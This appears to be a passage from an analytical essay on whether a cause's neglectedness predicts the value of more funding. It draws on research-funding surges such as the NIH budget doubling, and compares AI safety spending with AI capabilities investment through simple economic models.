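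The same cause may also be crowded to different degrees for workers and donors. Feng, who argues against using neglectedness as a universal measure, points out that a well-funded field may still lack people with the right skills, and that people take much longer to move between fields than money does. One proposed fix is to measure a field's effective resources as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of talent. If the good done is proportional to effective resources, quadrupling a field's funding doubles the value of an additional worker. If it grows with the logarithm of effective resources, the extra funding doesn't change the worker's value. The extra funding doesn't make the worker less useful in either case, so people choosing careers should mainly count the people already in a field. 80,000 Hours instead scores a problem by whichever input makes it look most crowded.

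*Replace neglectedness* (2023) proposes replacing neglectedness with MacAskill's alternative, leverage, which it defines as the difference one more person can make. It argues that people who always joined the emptiest of several equally good protests would never fill any of them, and that effective altruists risk endlessly searching for new causes instead of finishing work on existing ones. It also argues that protecting humanity can become more valuable as more people do it, because a safer future contains more expected lives.

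To illustrate the last argument, suppose one risk has a 20% chance of ending civilisation and a second, independent risk has a 50% chance. Cutting the first to 10% raises the chance of surviving both from 40% to 45%. If others had already cut the second risk to 10%, the same work would raise that chance from 72% to 81%, a gain almost twice as large. Progress on one risk therefore makes work on the other more valuable. Work on a single risk becomes more valuable as more people join only if this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

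Leverage in this sense is the marginal return itself, so it accounts for such cases, but it is harder for a donor to look up than a cause's staff and budget.

### When low spending is informative

Low spending best predicts high marginal impact when the donor can explain it by something other than the quality of the opportunities. Suppose other funders examined and sensibly rejected 80% of the neglected causes on a list, and these have a marginal return 0.3 times that of a typical funded cause. Funders overlooked or undervalued the other 20%, which have a return ten times as high as the typical funded cause. A donor who picks a cause at random gets 2.2 times the typical return on average, but one who can tell the two groups apart gets ten times. If the second group made up only 5% of the list, picking at random would give 0.8 times the typical return, and the list would be useful only to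 a donor prepared to investigate.

The comparison also works better between narrow problems of the same kind, such as malaria and diabetes, than between a disease and the long-term future. Similar problems are more likely to have similar returns curves, and mistakes in counting spending are more likely to affect both in the same way. Feng considers the heuristic valid when each piece of work has benefits that don't depend on the others, as is roughly true of bednets. Work that builds infrastructure or spreads a standard can instead become more valuable as others join in.

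Feng's main counterexample is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it in solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and its costs keep falling as production grows. Feng argues that further investment in solar could do more good than money for a neglected alternative such as geothermal. The falling costs don't establish this, because costs fall with each doubling of production, and doubling a small industry takes far less money than doubling solar. To compare the two, a donor would have to know how much cheaper a doubling would make each technology and how widely people could then use it.

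80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase while fewer than 100 people work on a problem. For causes that small, a donor learns more by asking whether anyone is ready to do the work than by comparing budgets. Funders could also help by publishing the causes they have examined and turned down, as some charity evaluators do with charities. Donors could then tell a rejected cause from one that nobody had considered.

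## What has happened when a field's funding rose suddenly?

Most of the evidence so far comes from fields that grew over decades or from fields of different sizes. A sudden rise in funding is a harder test of whether a field can use more money well, because a government can double a field's budget in five years, but training a scientist takes longer. Some of the money may therefore go into higher pay, bigger grants or weaker projects.

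Governments have funded surges in work towards a defined goal using largely known science, and in open-ended research on a disease or a whole branch of science. The tables give costs in 2024 dollars, converted using US consumer prices and rounded.

### Surges with a defined goal

| Surge | Duration | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | $35 billion | Atomic bombs of two designs |
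| Apollo | 1961–1969, from announcement to first landing | $250 billion, including later landings | People on the Moon |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $6 billion | The sequence of about 92% of the human genome |
| Operation Warp Speed | May to December 2020 | $22 billion committed by late 2020 | Two authorised Covid vaccines |

All four projects met their goals, three of them very fast. But in each case the key discoveries came before the surge in funding. Chemists split uranium in 1938, and biologists had a practical method for reading DNA by 1977. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA, the basis of both vaccines, for decades. The totals leave out that earlier work, so they understate the cost of reaching such a goal from scratch.

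Large budgets also let managers try several methods at once. The Manhattan Project separated uranium in more than one way while also producing plutonium. Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccines and paid for doses before trials had shown which ones worked. A second method usually adds less than the first, because it matters only if the first fails. If each has an independent 50% chance of working, the first raises the chance of success from zero to 50%, and the second raises it to 75%. Trying them one after the other would save money if the first worked but take longer if it didn't. The managers accepted a lower return per dollar to finish sooner.

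It is hard to say how much sooner the extra funding brought results. Pfizer and BioNTech won the first US authorisation for a Covid vaccine without Warp Speed money for its development, although a government order worth nearly $2 billion guaranteed them a buyer. The Human Genome Project had a private rival, Celera, which produced its own draft of the genome at the same time.

### Open-ended surges

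| Surge | Yearly budget before | Yearly budget after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute, 1971–1976 | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion | Cancer death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1998–2003 | $26 billion | $46 billion | No clear acceleration in publications |
| Alzheimer's research at the NIH, 2011–2024 | $0.6 billion | $3.8 billion | Drugs that modestly slow decline |

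When President Nixon asked for more cancer research in 1971, he compared the task to splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. Critics objected that the necessary science did not exist yet. Biologists had not identified the genes whose mutations cause human cancers, so nobody could draw up a plan like NASA's. Treatments for childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer improved within about a decade, but the overall cancer death rate kept rising for twenty years. It later fell, in large part because people gave up smoking, but also because of research.

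In January 2011, President Obama signed a law requiring a national plan for Alzheimer's disease, and the plan set the goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025. Most of the extra research money came after 2015. (The 2024 budget also includes related dementias, which exaggerates the growth somewhat.) Lecanemab, which US regulators fully approved in 2023, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in its main trial. That falls well short of the goal, and the extra money contributed little to the drug, because companies developed it from ideas already decades old. The money may still lead to better treatments, since basic research can take twenty years to reach patients.

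The two kinds of surge look different partly because people judge them against different goals. The Human Genome Project counts as a success because its goal was to produce a sequence. If its goal had been to cure common diseases, it would look much more like the cancer effort.

### The NIH doubling

The NIH is the main funder of basic biological research in the United States. Congress wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years, but President Clinton's administration chose to do it in five. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the result as a warning for other sciences that hoped for a similar doubling.

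The budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion in nominal dollars, an increase of 76% after consumer inflation, or 66% after inflation in the cost of biomedical research. In the decade before, real funding had grown by only 40%. The budget then rose by just 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and not at all in 2006 and 2007. Because of inflation, it bought 10.9% less biomedical research in 2007 than in 2004.

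The number of scientists grew much less than the funding. Full-time senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13% during the doubling, and postdocs in biology by 18%. (Postdocs have doctorates and work in a senior scientist's laboratory, usually on temporary contracts.) Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad. These counts leave out technicians and students, but much of the money must still have gone into more spending per scientist. The average new research grant grew from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, a rise of nearly 40% after inflation.

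Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to detect any effect on scientific output. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine's share of American papers did not rise despite their larger share of the research budget. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account of the episode in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also reports no dramatic increase in high-quality research.

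Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning only slightly increased how much a scientist published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Some who missed out may have found money elsewhere, in which case the comparison understates the effect of research funding.

None of this proves that the doubling failed. Papers may have improved in quality but not increased in number, and some of the benefits would have appeared after the study ended. Output might also have fallen without the money. Freeman and Van Reenen concluded only that the NIH probably got less science from a rapid increase than it would have from a steadier one.

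### After the growth stopped

Figures for the NIH's main grants to individual scientists, called R01s, and a few equivalent kinds of grant show what happened when the budget levelled off.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from scientists without an earlier grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Their success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from scientists with an earlier grant | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
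| Their success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| Total grants awarded | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |

In 2006 the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than in 1998, although its budget had just over doubled in cash terms. Across both groups, the success rate fell from 30% to 21% in three years. About 60% of that fall came from fewer awards, and the rest from more applications.

Awards dropped suddenly partly because each grant commits the agency to several years of payments. *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* predicts the number of awards fairly well by subtracting these commitments from each year's budget and assuming the remainder goes to new grants. Its predictions are least accurate for 2000 to 2006, because the NIH changed its programmes during the doubling of its budget.

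Suppose every grant runs for four years at a constant yearly cost, and a budget that has long been stable grows by 15% a year for five years and then stays level. In the last year of growth, the money for new grants is 2.6 times what it was before the surge. The next year it falls by 36%, even though nobody has cut the budget, because the budget has stopped growing and older grants still need paying.

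Scientists responded to worse odds by applying more often. The success rate for new-project proposals fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. A scientist who submits two proposals with a 16% chance each has a 29% chance of winning at least one, if the decisions are independent. A second proposal makes sense for that scientist, but when everyone submits one, the success rate falls further and reviewers have more to read. By 2007, only 28% of successful new projects had won funding at the first attempt, down from 51% in 2003. The other applicants had to revise and resubmit, which could delay the work by about a year.

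The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other university science, had tried to avoid this by making its grants larger, hoping that scientists would then spend less time writing proposals. But it barely increased the number of grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 30% in 1997 to 21% in 2006. Winners submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in the late 1990s and 2.2 by the mid-2000s. Larger grants gave scientists more reason to reapply, because each award was worth more and a smaller share of proposals succeeded.

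### Young researchers

Much of the harm fell on young scientists. Senior scientists expand their labs by hiring postdocs and students, who then look for independent posts a few years later. Those who joined during the NIH doubling finished their training when there was little new money and more competitors. In the 1970s, about three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s to find jobs in academic research.

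This trend began before the doubling. The number of postdocs per tenured life scientist rose from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. The average age at which scientists won their first R01 rose from about 35 in 1970 to 37 in the mid-1980s and 43 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute most of the shift towards older scientists to changes in how laboratories are organised, which give established scientists an advantage in the competition for grants. They criticise the NIH for not using five years of rapidly growing budgets to improve the prospects of young researchers.

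They also give an economic argument for doing so. A research project produces findings that anyone can use, but it also teaches the researcher new skills. If two researchers are equally good, a younger one with thirty years of work ahead will use those skills for longer than an older one with five. A field's funders can lose this benefit if they train many people during a surge and then have no jobs for them.

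### Money that raises pay

If few additional scientists are available, funders bid against each other for those who are. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with pay data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. Most research spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. According to the column *rerouting the pork barrel*, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such increases. This makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result.

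Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a government dollar buys may be 30% to 50% too high. The true effect would then be between two thirds and about three quarters of the estimate. Suppose a field spends its whole budget on salaries and the budget grows by 50%. If pay rises by 20%, the field can employ only 25% more people.

Higher pay can also reduce research elsewhere. A computer company without government contracts has to pay more for electrical engineers when the government is hiring them, so it may do less research. A donor who counted only the researchers employed with the new money would miss this loss.

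Some of the effect on pay should fade with time, because better pay attracts people into a profession, but this depends on whether they can get the training. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that American policy had encouraged companies to hire more scientists without asking whether universities would train more. If universities don't, even a permanent increase in funding may keep going partly into pay.

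### The price of a change of topic

A field can also grow by attracting scientists who already work on something else. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money this takes. The NIH spends most of its research funding on projects that scientists propose themselves, but it sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers used text-comparison software to measure how similar each invitation was to a scientist's earlier papers, and then examined who applied.

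Scientists might ignore a large pot of money because they expect many rivals for it, which would make them seem less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect and adjusted for this. Scientists still strongly preferred familiar work. A scientist would need about four times as much expected grant money to accept a change of topic of one standard deviation, a measure of how much new proposals typically vary in their distance from a scientist's past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the working paper's figure of an extra $1 million a year.

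A change of that size is small. In an example from the online appendix to Myers's study, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be more similar to that work than usual, and developing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as similar as average. It would take a fourfold increase in expected funding to move the virologist from the dengue project to the average one.

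Familiar topics also attract some scientists far more than others. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile of closeness. A funder who wants to expand a neglected field may therefore attract a few eager people but hardly anyone else at a similar price.

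These figures measure how much money it takes to make a scientist willing to change topics, and some of that money is simply a reward for changing. They do not mean that research on a new topic costs four times as much to carry out. Myers found that more productive scientists won the targeted grants, which may more than offset the additional cost. Myers (2024) adds in the lecture slides *The Economics of Science* that the changes of direction lasted and that targeted grants led to at least as many publications as ordinary ones. However, the NIH used such grants on a modest scale. A surge that needed thousands of scientists to change topics would have to persuade people whose current work is much further from the new topic.

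### The quality of work after a move

In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues examined what happens to scientists who do change topic. According to a Nature Asia press release, they measured how far each new work departed from its authors' earlier research, using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015. Impact fell steadily as the distance grew. About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' past work were among the 5% most cited, compared with only 2.2% of those furthest from it.

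The Covid pandemic resembled a sudden rise in funding, because scientists from many fields quickly began working on one problem. Their Covid papers had high impact overall because so many people wanted the results, but the impact was lower for scientists who had moved further from their earlier research. A scientist could therefore gain citations by joining a booming field while contributing less to it than someone who had worked in it for years.

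Citations may exaggerate the penalty, because newcomers are less well known in their new field and good work by an unknown author can take longer to be recognized. An anonymous review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but suggests two alternative explanations, the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also criticizes the study for paying too little attention to the benefits of moving. One of those benefits matters a lot for a neglected field. If nobody works there, a newcomer's below-average paper may still be the best one available.

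Hiring people at the start of their careers doesn't fully avoid the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants who wanted to change discipline were at a disadvantage in doctoral admissions, before they had any reputation to lose. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions disadvantage. This last finding is only suggestive, and better applicants may simply find better-connected referees, but it is consistent with the advantage that fields with existing mentors have over empty ones.

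### What extra money buys in ordinary times

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) measured a benefit of funding, whereas the studies of pay and of changes in topic describe drawbacks. It found that an additional $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more patents by private companies.

The NIH gives more money to areas that look promising, and those areas might have produced more patents anyway. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using a quirk in the funding rules. A panel of specialists in one area of science scores each application, but the application competes for money within an institute that covers a disease and receives applications from many panels. The institute compares applications by their rank within their own panel's results, not by their scores. An application can therefore win or lose money because of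 the other applications its panel happened to review. As a result, some combinations of disease and science receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

Myers also reports in the same slides that half of the additional patents were for a different disease from the one the NIH had meant to support. Companies' total research spending rose, so they did not simply move their efforts from one area to another. Each dollar of NIH money led to an estimated $0.40 to $1.70 of drug revenue in present value. Revenue is not the same as benefit to patients, but the study shows that extra public money produced measurable results even in a field that already received billions.

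There is little reason to expect that the rate of 2.3 patents per $10 million held throughout the NIH doubling, which would have meant about 3,000 more patents a year from the additional $13 billion a year. The rate was estimated from windfalls that were small changes in the funding of particular areas, and each area could expand without much effect on pay or on the supply of postdocs across biology. It is a marginal return at roughly the existing level of spending, and a surge moves the whole field away from that level. The spillovers between diseases also make a poor result for any one disease hard to interpret. Money for Alzheimer's research may have helped patients with other conditions, and the table of surges would not show it.

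### The surges people forget

The successes with a defined goal come from a biased sample. People who want a large research programme compare it to the Manhattan Project or Apollo, and rarely to the US effort to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. That project ran from 1946 to 1961 and cost about $1 billion, or more than $10 billion in today's dollars. Its goal was clear and engineers understood the physics, but no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

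People who remember successes better than failures can greatly overestimate how often projects succeed. Suppose 40 of 100 large projects succeed, and people remember 90% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. They will remember 36 successes and 12 failures, and so believe that 75% of such projects succeed rather than 40%.

Governments are also more likely to fund a surge when experts think the goal is within reach, so even a complete list of past surges would overstate what the same money could achieve in a field where no expert thinks so. But the government funded a surge in cancer research even though many experts thought it was too early.

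Better evidence on the effect of money has to come from comparisons in which chance decides who receives more, like the one Azoulay and colleagues made. Nobody can run such a comparison for an entire surge like the NIH doubling, because there is no way to observe what would have happened in the United States if the budget had kept growing slowly.

### Speed and size

Even without that comparison, one can separate the cost of growing quickly from the cost of being large. Freeman and Van Reenen borrowed a model that economists use for investment in factories:

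researchers this year = new recruits + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. Its funders want 2,000 researchers. Once they get there, the field will need 100 recruits a year. The number it has to recruit on the way depends on how quickly it grows:

| Years taken to double | Recruits per year during growth | Recruits per year afterwards | Fall when growth ends |
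|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 271 | 100 | 63% |
| 10 | 175 | 100 | 43% |
| 20 | 128 | 100 | 22% |

The field ends up the same size in every row, so returns that diminish with size cannot explain the difference. When a field grows rapidly, universities build training programmes that they soon have to shrink, and a generation of students enters the field just before most of the openings disappear.

Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that disruption rises faster than the speed of growth, so setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If each year's disruption is proportional to the square of the number of researchers added that year, adding 1,000 researchers evenly over ten years causes half as much total disruption as adding them evenly over five.

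One drawback of slower growth is that it provides about 2,500 fewer years of researchers' work over the same ten years. For biomedical research in 1998, with no deadline and decades of work ahead, accepting that loss to reduce disruption would probably have been reasonable. During the pandemic it would have been a terrible choice, because thousands of people were dying every day.

It also matters whether the field has to last. NASA's budget fell by about two thirds in real terms between 1966 and 1975, which was hard on its engineers, but NASA still reached the Moon. A temporary peak in funding can suit a project that ends when it reaches its goal. Biomedical research has no such end, so it matters more how many capable scientists the field can keep.

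The percentage growth rate alone doesn't reliably show how much strain a surge will cause. Real spending on Alzheimer's research grew by about 15% a year for thirteen years, compared with 12% a year for five years during the NIH doubling. But Alzheimer's research was a small part of biomedicine and could recruit from the rest of it, while the doubling affected most of American biomedicine at once. Myers's results imply that even scientists in nearby fields are expensive to attract, though much less so than those in distant fields.

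Freeman and Van Reenen advised governments to raise research spending smoothly to a chosen share of the economy and keep it there, instead of aiming to double a budget by a certain date. Because Congress sets budgets every year and cannot easily promise this, they suggested adding a small payment to each grant that universities would have to save to support researchers when funding growth slowed. They also proposed using part of the tax relief for company research to steady the funding of basic science, but they had too little evidence to predict how well either scheme would work.

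## Should AI safety spending be compared with AI capabilities spending?

People who call AI safety neglected often compare its budget with spending on AI capabilities, the work of making AI systems more powerful. For example, *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page in a machine-assisted wiki, lists safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and capabilities investment at more than $100 billion. It gives a ratio of roughly 100 to 1 or 150 to 1, but notes that this depends heavily on what counts as safety.

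Absolute neglectedness depends only on a cause's own resources, while relative neglectedness compares them with something else. If safety spending quadruples while capabilities spending grows tenfold, safety becomes less neglected in absolute terms but more neglected in relative terms. Safety spending can also be compared with other large efforts. In 2023, Jackson Wagner answered the forum question *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* by pointing to the US military-industrial complex and the global campaigns against climate change. Those examples show how large an effort a society can make, but capabilities spending could also change what a dollar of safety work achieves. Whether it does, and in which direction, depends on how the two kinds of work interact.

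### Three models

Let s be safety spending, c capabilities spending and k a constant.

In an independent model, the benefit is k ln(s), the logarithmic law again. The marginal return is k/s, so it doesn't depend on capabilities spending. This model would be right if safety researchers faced a fixed list of problems that stayed equally hard however much companies invested in capabilities.

Capabilities spending doesn't affect the marginal return on safety spending even in a pace model, which seems to be the model that advocates of the ratio need. In this model, safety has to keep up with capabilities, and the benefit is k ln(s/c), where s is safety spending and c is capabilities spending. This equals k ln(s) − k ln(c), so capabilities spending only subtracts an amount that safety funders can't change, and the marginal return is still k/s. As c grows, the world gets more dangerous, but another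 dollar of safety work improves it by as much as before.

In a contest model, the chance of a good outcome is s/(s + c), like the chance of winning a raffle with s of the s + c tickets. The marginal return on safety spending is c/(s + c)². The table shows how each model's result changes when s rises from 1 to 4 and c from 100 to 1,000, with k set to 1. Only changes within a row are meaningful, because the models measure benefit in different units.

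| Model | Total before | Total after | Marginal return before | Marginal return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ln(s) | 0 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pace, ln(s/c) | −4.61 | −5.52 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Contest, s/(s + c) | 0.0099 | 0.0040 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 |

Capabilities spending has risen from 100 to 250 times safety spending, yet the marginal return on safety spending has fallen in every row. It has fallen most in the contest, by a factor of about ten. Nearly all of that fall comes from the growth of capabilities spending, since it would have been almost the same if safety spending had stayed at 1. One more ticket adds about a percentage point to the chance of winning when there are 101 tickets, but only a tenth of a percentage point when there are 1,004. A gentler contest, which uses the square roots of s and c, gives a sixfold fall.

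In a contest, growth in capabilities raises the marginal return on safety spending only while safety is ahead, because for a given s the return peaks when c equals s. Comparing budgets isn't enough to tell whether safety is ahead, since a dollar of capabilities spending may do much less to cause a catastrophe than a dollar of safety work does to prevent one. Suppose it takes $1,000 of capabilities spending to offset $1 of safety spending. With s at 1, a rise in c from 100 to 1,000 then triples the marginal return, from 0.08 to 0.25. So in this model, the ratio of capabilities to safety spending supports giving more to safety when safety has been ahead and capabilities are catching up. People who cite the ratio rarely have that situation in mind.

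The argument from the ratio works best if the harm at stake grows with capabilities. If the harm grows in proportion to c, the marginal return in the pace model becomes kc/s, which is the ratio multiplied by a constant. In the contest, the growing harm only cancels out the fall in the marginal return, which stays close to constant. Some harms probably grow this way, since companies that spend more put AI into more hospitals, banks and power grids, but human extinction can't get any larger. Someone who already thinks extinction is at stake would therefore need a different argument for treating a rising ratio as a reason to give.

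The ratio is more useful for comparing safety research with efforts to slow capabilities down. In both the pace model and the contest, adding a dollar to safety does c/s times as much good as removing a dollar from capabilities. At 100 to 1, a campaign for slower development would have to prevent more than $100 of capabilities spending for each dollar it spent to beat safety research, and at 250 to 1, more than $250. This would be hard for a boycott to achieve, though perhaps not for a law.

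### How much companies spend on capabilities

The most quoted figures are for capital spending by the largest technology companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $359 billion in 2025, up from $31 billion a decade earlier, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the figures these companies gave investors and finds they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, about twice the 2025 total. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives higher figures of $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, probably because it covers more companies or treats leases differently.

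These totals leave out private companies and most of the world outside the United States, and they include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for both by counting the big companies' spending above its 2022 level as AI investment and adding other firms. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide.

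Most of that money does not pay for making AI more powerful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power (compute) at the end of 2025. With Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still under half. The rest was used for other purposes, such as running other companies' models and advertising systems. The leading developers also use some of their compute to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research and development. If the same was true of the other leading developers, and if investment was split in the same proportions as compute use, their research and development would account for less than a quarter of the $1 trillion.

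Capital spending also buys equipment that lasts for years, while safety budgets mostly pay for a single year's work. Google told investors that about 65% of its latest infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and forty. If all four companies divide their spending this way and data centres last twenty years, what they buy in 2026 costs about $92 billion per year of use.

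The next table compares these amounts with $1 billion of safety spending, a round figure within the wiki's range.

| What counts as capabilities | Amount | Ratio to $1 billion of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI investment, 2026 | about $1,000 billion | 1,000 to 1 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 730 to 1 |
| Leading developers' research share of global investment | under $250 billion | under 250 to 1 |
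| Yearly cost of the four companies' 2026 purchases | about $92 billion | 92 to 1 |
| All of OpenAI's costs, 2025 | $34 billion | 34 to 1 |

The last row comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, mostly for compute, so adding OpenAI's costs to Microsoft's capital spending would count some machines twice.

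Which capabilities spending to compare with safety spending depends on what makes the safety problem harder. If the worry is that new models will be more capable than anyone can understand, the comparison should include research staff, experiments and training runs. Data centres that serve customers matter more for misuse, or for the work of monitoring millions of AI agents. Half-built data centres do nothing yet, but they are a good guide to what companies will be able to train in two years. Research staff should be counted in every case. Counting people instead of dollars usually makes the gap between safety and capabilities look smaller, because so much of the capabilities money buys chips.

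Both sides of the ratio should also cover the same organisations. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using rough labels, that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, a ratio of about 16 to 1 within its research. The company spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Gan calculates from the same filing that at least 73% of its compute spending went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If 73% was research and the July week was typical, safety compute cost Anthropic very roughly $400 million in six months. An analyst who counts Anthropic's whole budget as capabilities, and only grants to nonprofits as safety, would leave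 that sum out of the safety total.

Published research is a poor substitute for such accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by what they publish, but one reader objected that labs rarely publish the work that improves their best models. The share of safety papers therefore overstates the share of safety work.

### Work that is both

Some research, such as training models on people's judgements, makes AI both safer and more powerful. How an analyst classifies such work can change the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending more than years of growth do. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on capabilities and funders spend $1 billion on safety. If $10 billion of the companies' work also makes their models more reliable or easier to control, counting it as safety spending instead changes the ratio from 100:1 to about 8:1.

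A donor should count this work when judging how many opportunities are left, because it uses them up regardless of why companies do it. But companies have commercial reasons to pay for it themselves. The safety work that most needs donors is the kind that doesn't help sell a product, and the overall ratio of safety to capabilities spending doesn't measure how much of that work there is.

Safety work that speeds up capabilities could also do harm. Suppose each dollar of safety research advances capabilities as much as θ dollars of ordinary capabilities spending. In the pace model and the contest, the research helps on balance if θ is below c/s. When c/s is 100, a typical project with a θ of 0.2 loses only 0.2% of its value. The exceptions are rare discoveries that advance capabilities as much as ordinary spending of hundreds of times their cost. A method that turns a laboratory model into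 a product used by a billion people may well be one, since the revenue pays for the next round of training.

The overlap between safety and capability research makes any required share of safety spending hard to enforce. As Gan notes, a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but has more trouble telling safety research from capability research. A company that had to use a fifth of its compute for safety could meet much of the requirement by relabelling capability research as safety research.

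### Does safety research have to match the scale of what it studies?

Some researchers think that most important safety work needs only theory or small, old models. They point out that safety and capabilities have often advanced separately, and that bigger models bring new dangers faster than they bring new ways to prevent them. Others reply that behaviours such as deceiving an evaluator appear only in capable models, so a method that works on a small model may fail on a capable one.

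Even if the second group is right, safety budgets need not grow as fast as capabilities budgets. A company trains a large model once, at great expense, and researchers can then test it many times for a tiny fraction of that cost. Outside researchers often need access to the model for such tests, which money alone doesn't buy. Research on training itself can cost far more. For example, to find out whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a large model safer, someone has to train a large model without it.

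Suppose each such experiment costs 1% of a full training run. With a budget of $1 billion, researchers can do 1,000 experiments when a run costs $100 million, but only 100 when it costs $1 billion. If returns are logarithmic in the number of experiments, this is the pace model. Each extra dollar buys a tenth as many experiments, but each extra experiment is worth ten times as much because researchers have done fewer, so the marginal return per dollar stays the same. The independent model suits theory and cheap tests better, since their cost doesn't rise with the cost of training.

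Several proposals would tie safety to a share of capabilities spending. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 requires internal safety teams and outside auditors but, as Gan points out, sets no share of compute for safety. A fixed share is simple to announce and keeps safety from shrinking relative to capabilities. But judging whether a fifth or a third is a good share requires a model of what the extra compute would achieve.

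### A model of safety compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built such a model in November 2026. A single AI company divides its compute among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Its total compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in every field, and throughout this period there is some danger that people permanently lose control of it. The danger at any moment is

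(risk from using AI at this level + risk from making it more capable) × e^(−S)

where S is accumulated safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves all later danger. A regulator wants to reduce the total risk but may cost customers no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. It also may not delay any advance by more than a year.

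In the model, half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for instance through studying AI that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

The risk levels are inputs to the model. Gan took the higher one, a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also ran the model with 25%. All the other percentages in this table are outputs of the model, not estimates of real risk.

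| Safety's share of compute | Risk in the high case | Risk in the low case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout, taken from customers | 58% | 16% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5%, taken from customers | 51% | 14% |

Customers lose no more in the bottom row than in the row above it. Spending early works better because knowledge gained in the first months provides protection in all the months that follow. Customers also lose less when the company takes compute from them early, because it has less compute and weaker models then. The columns have different starting points, but in both the front-loaded plan cuts the total danger over the 18 months by almost half.

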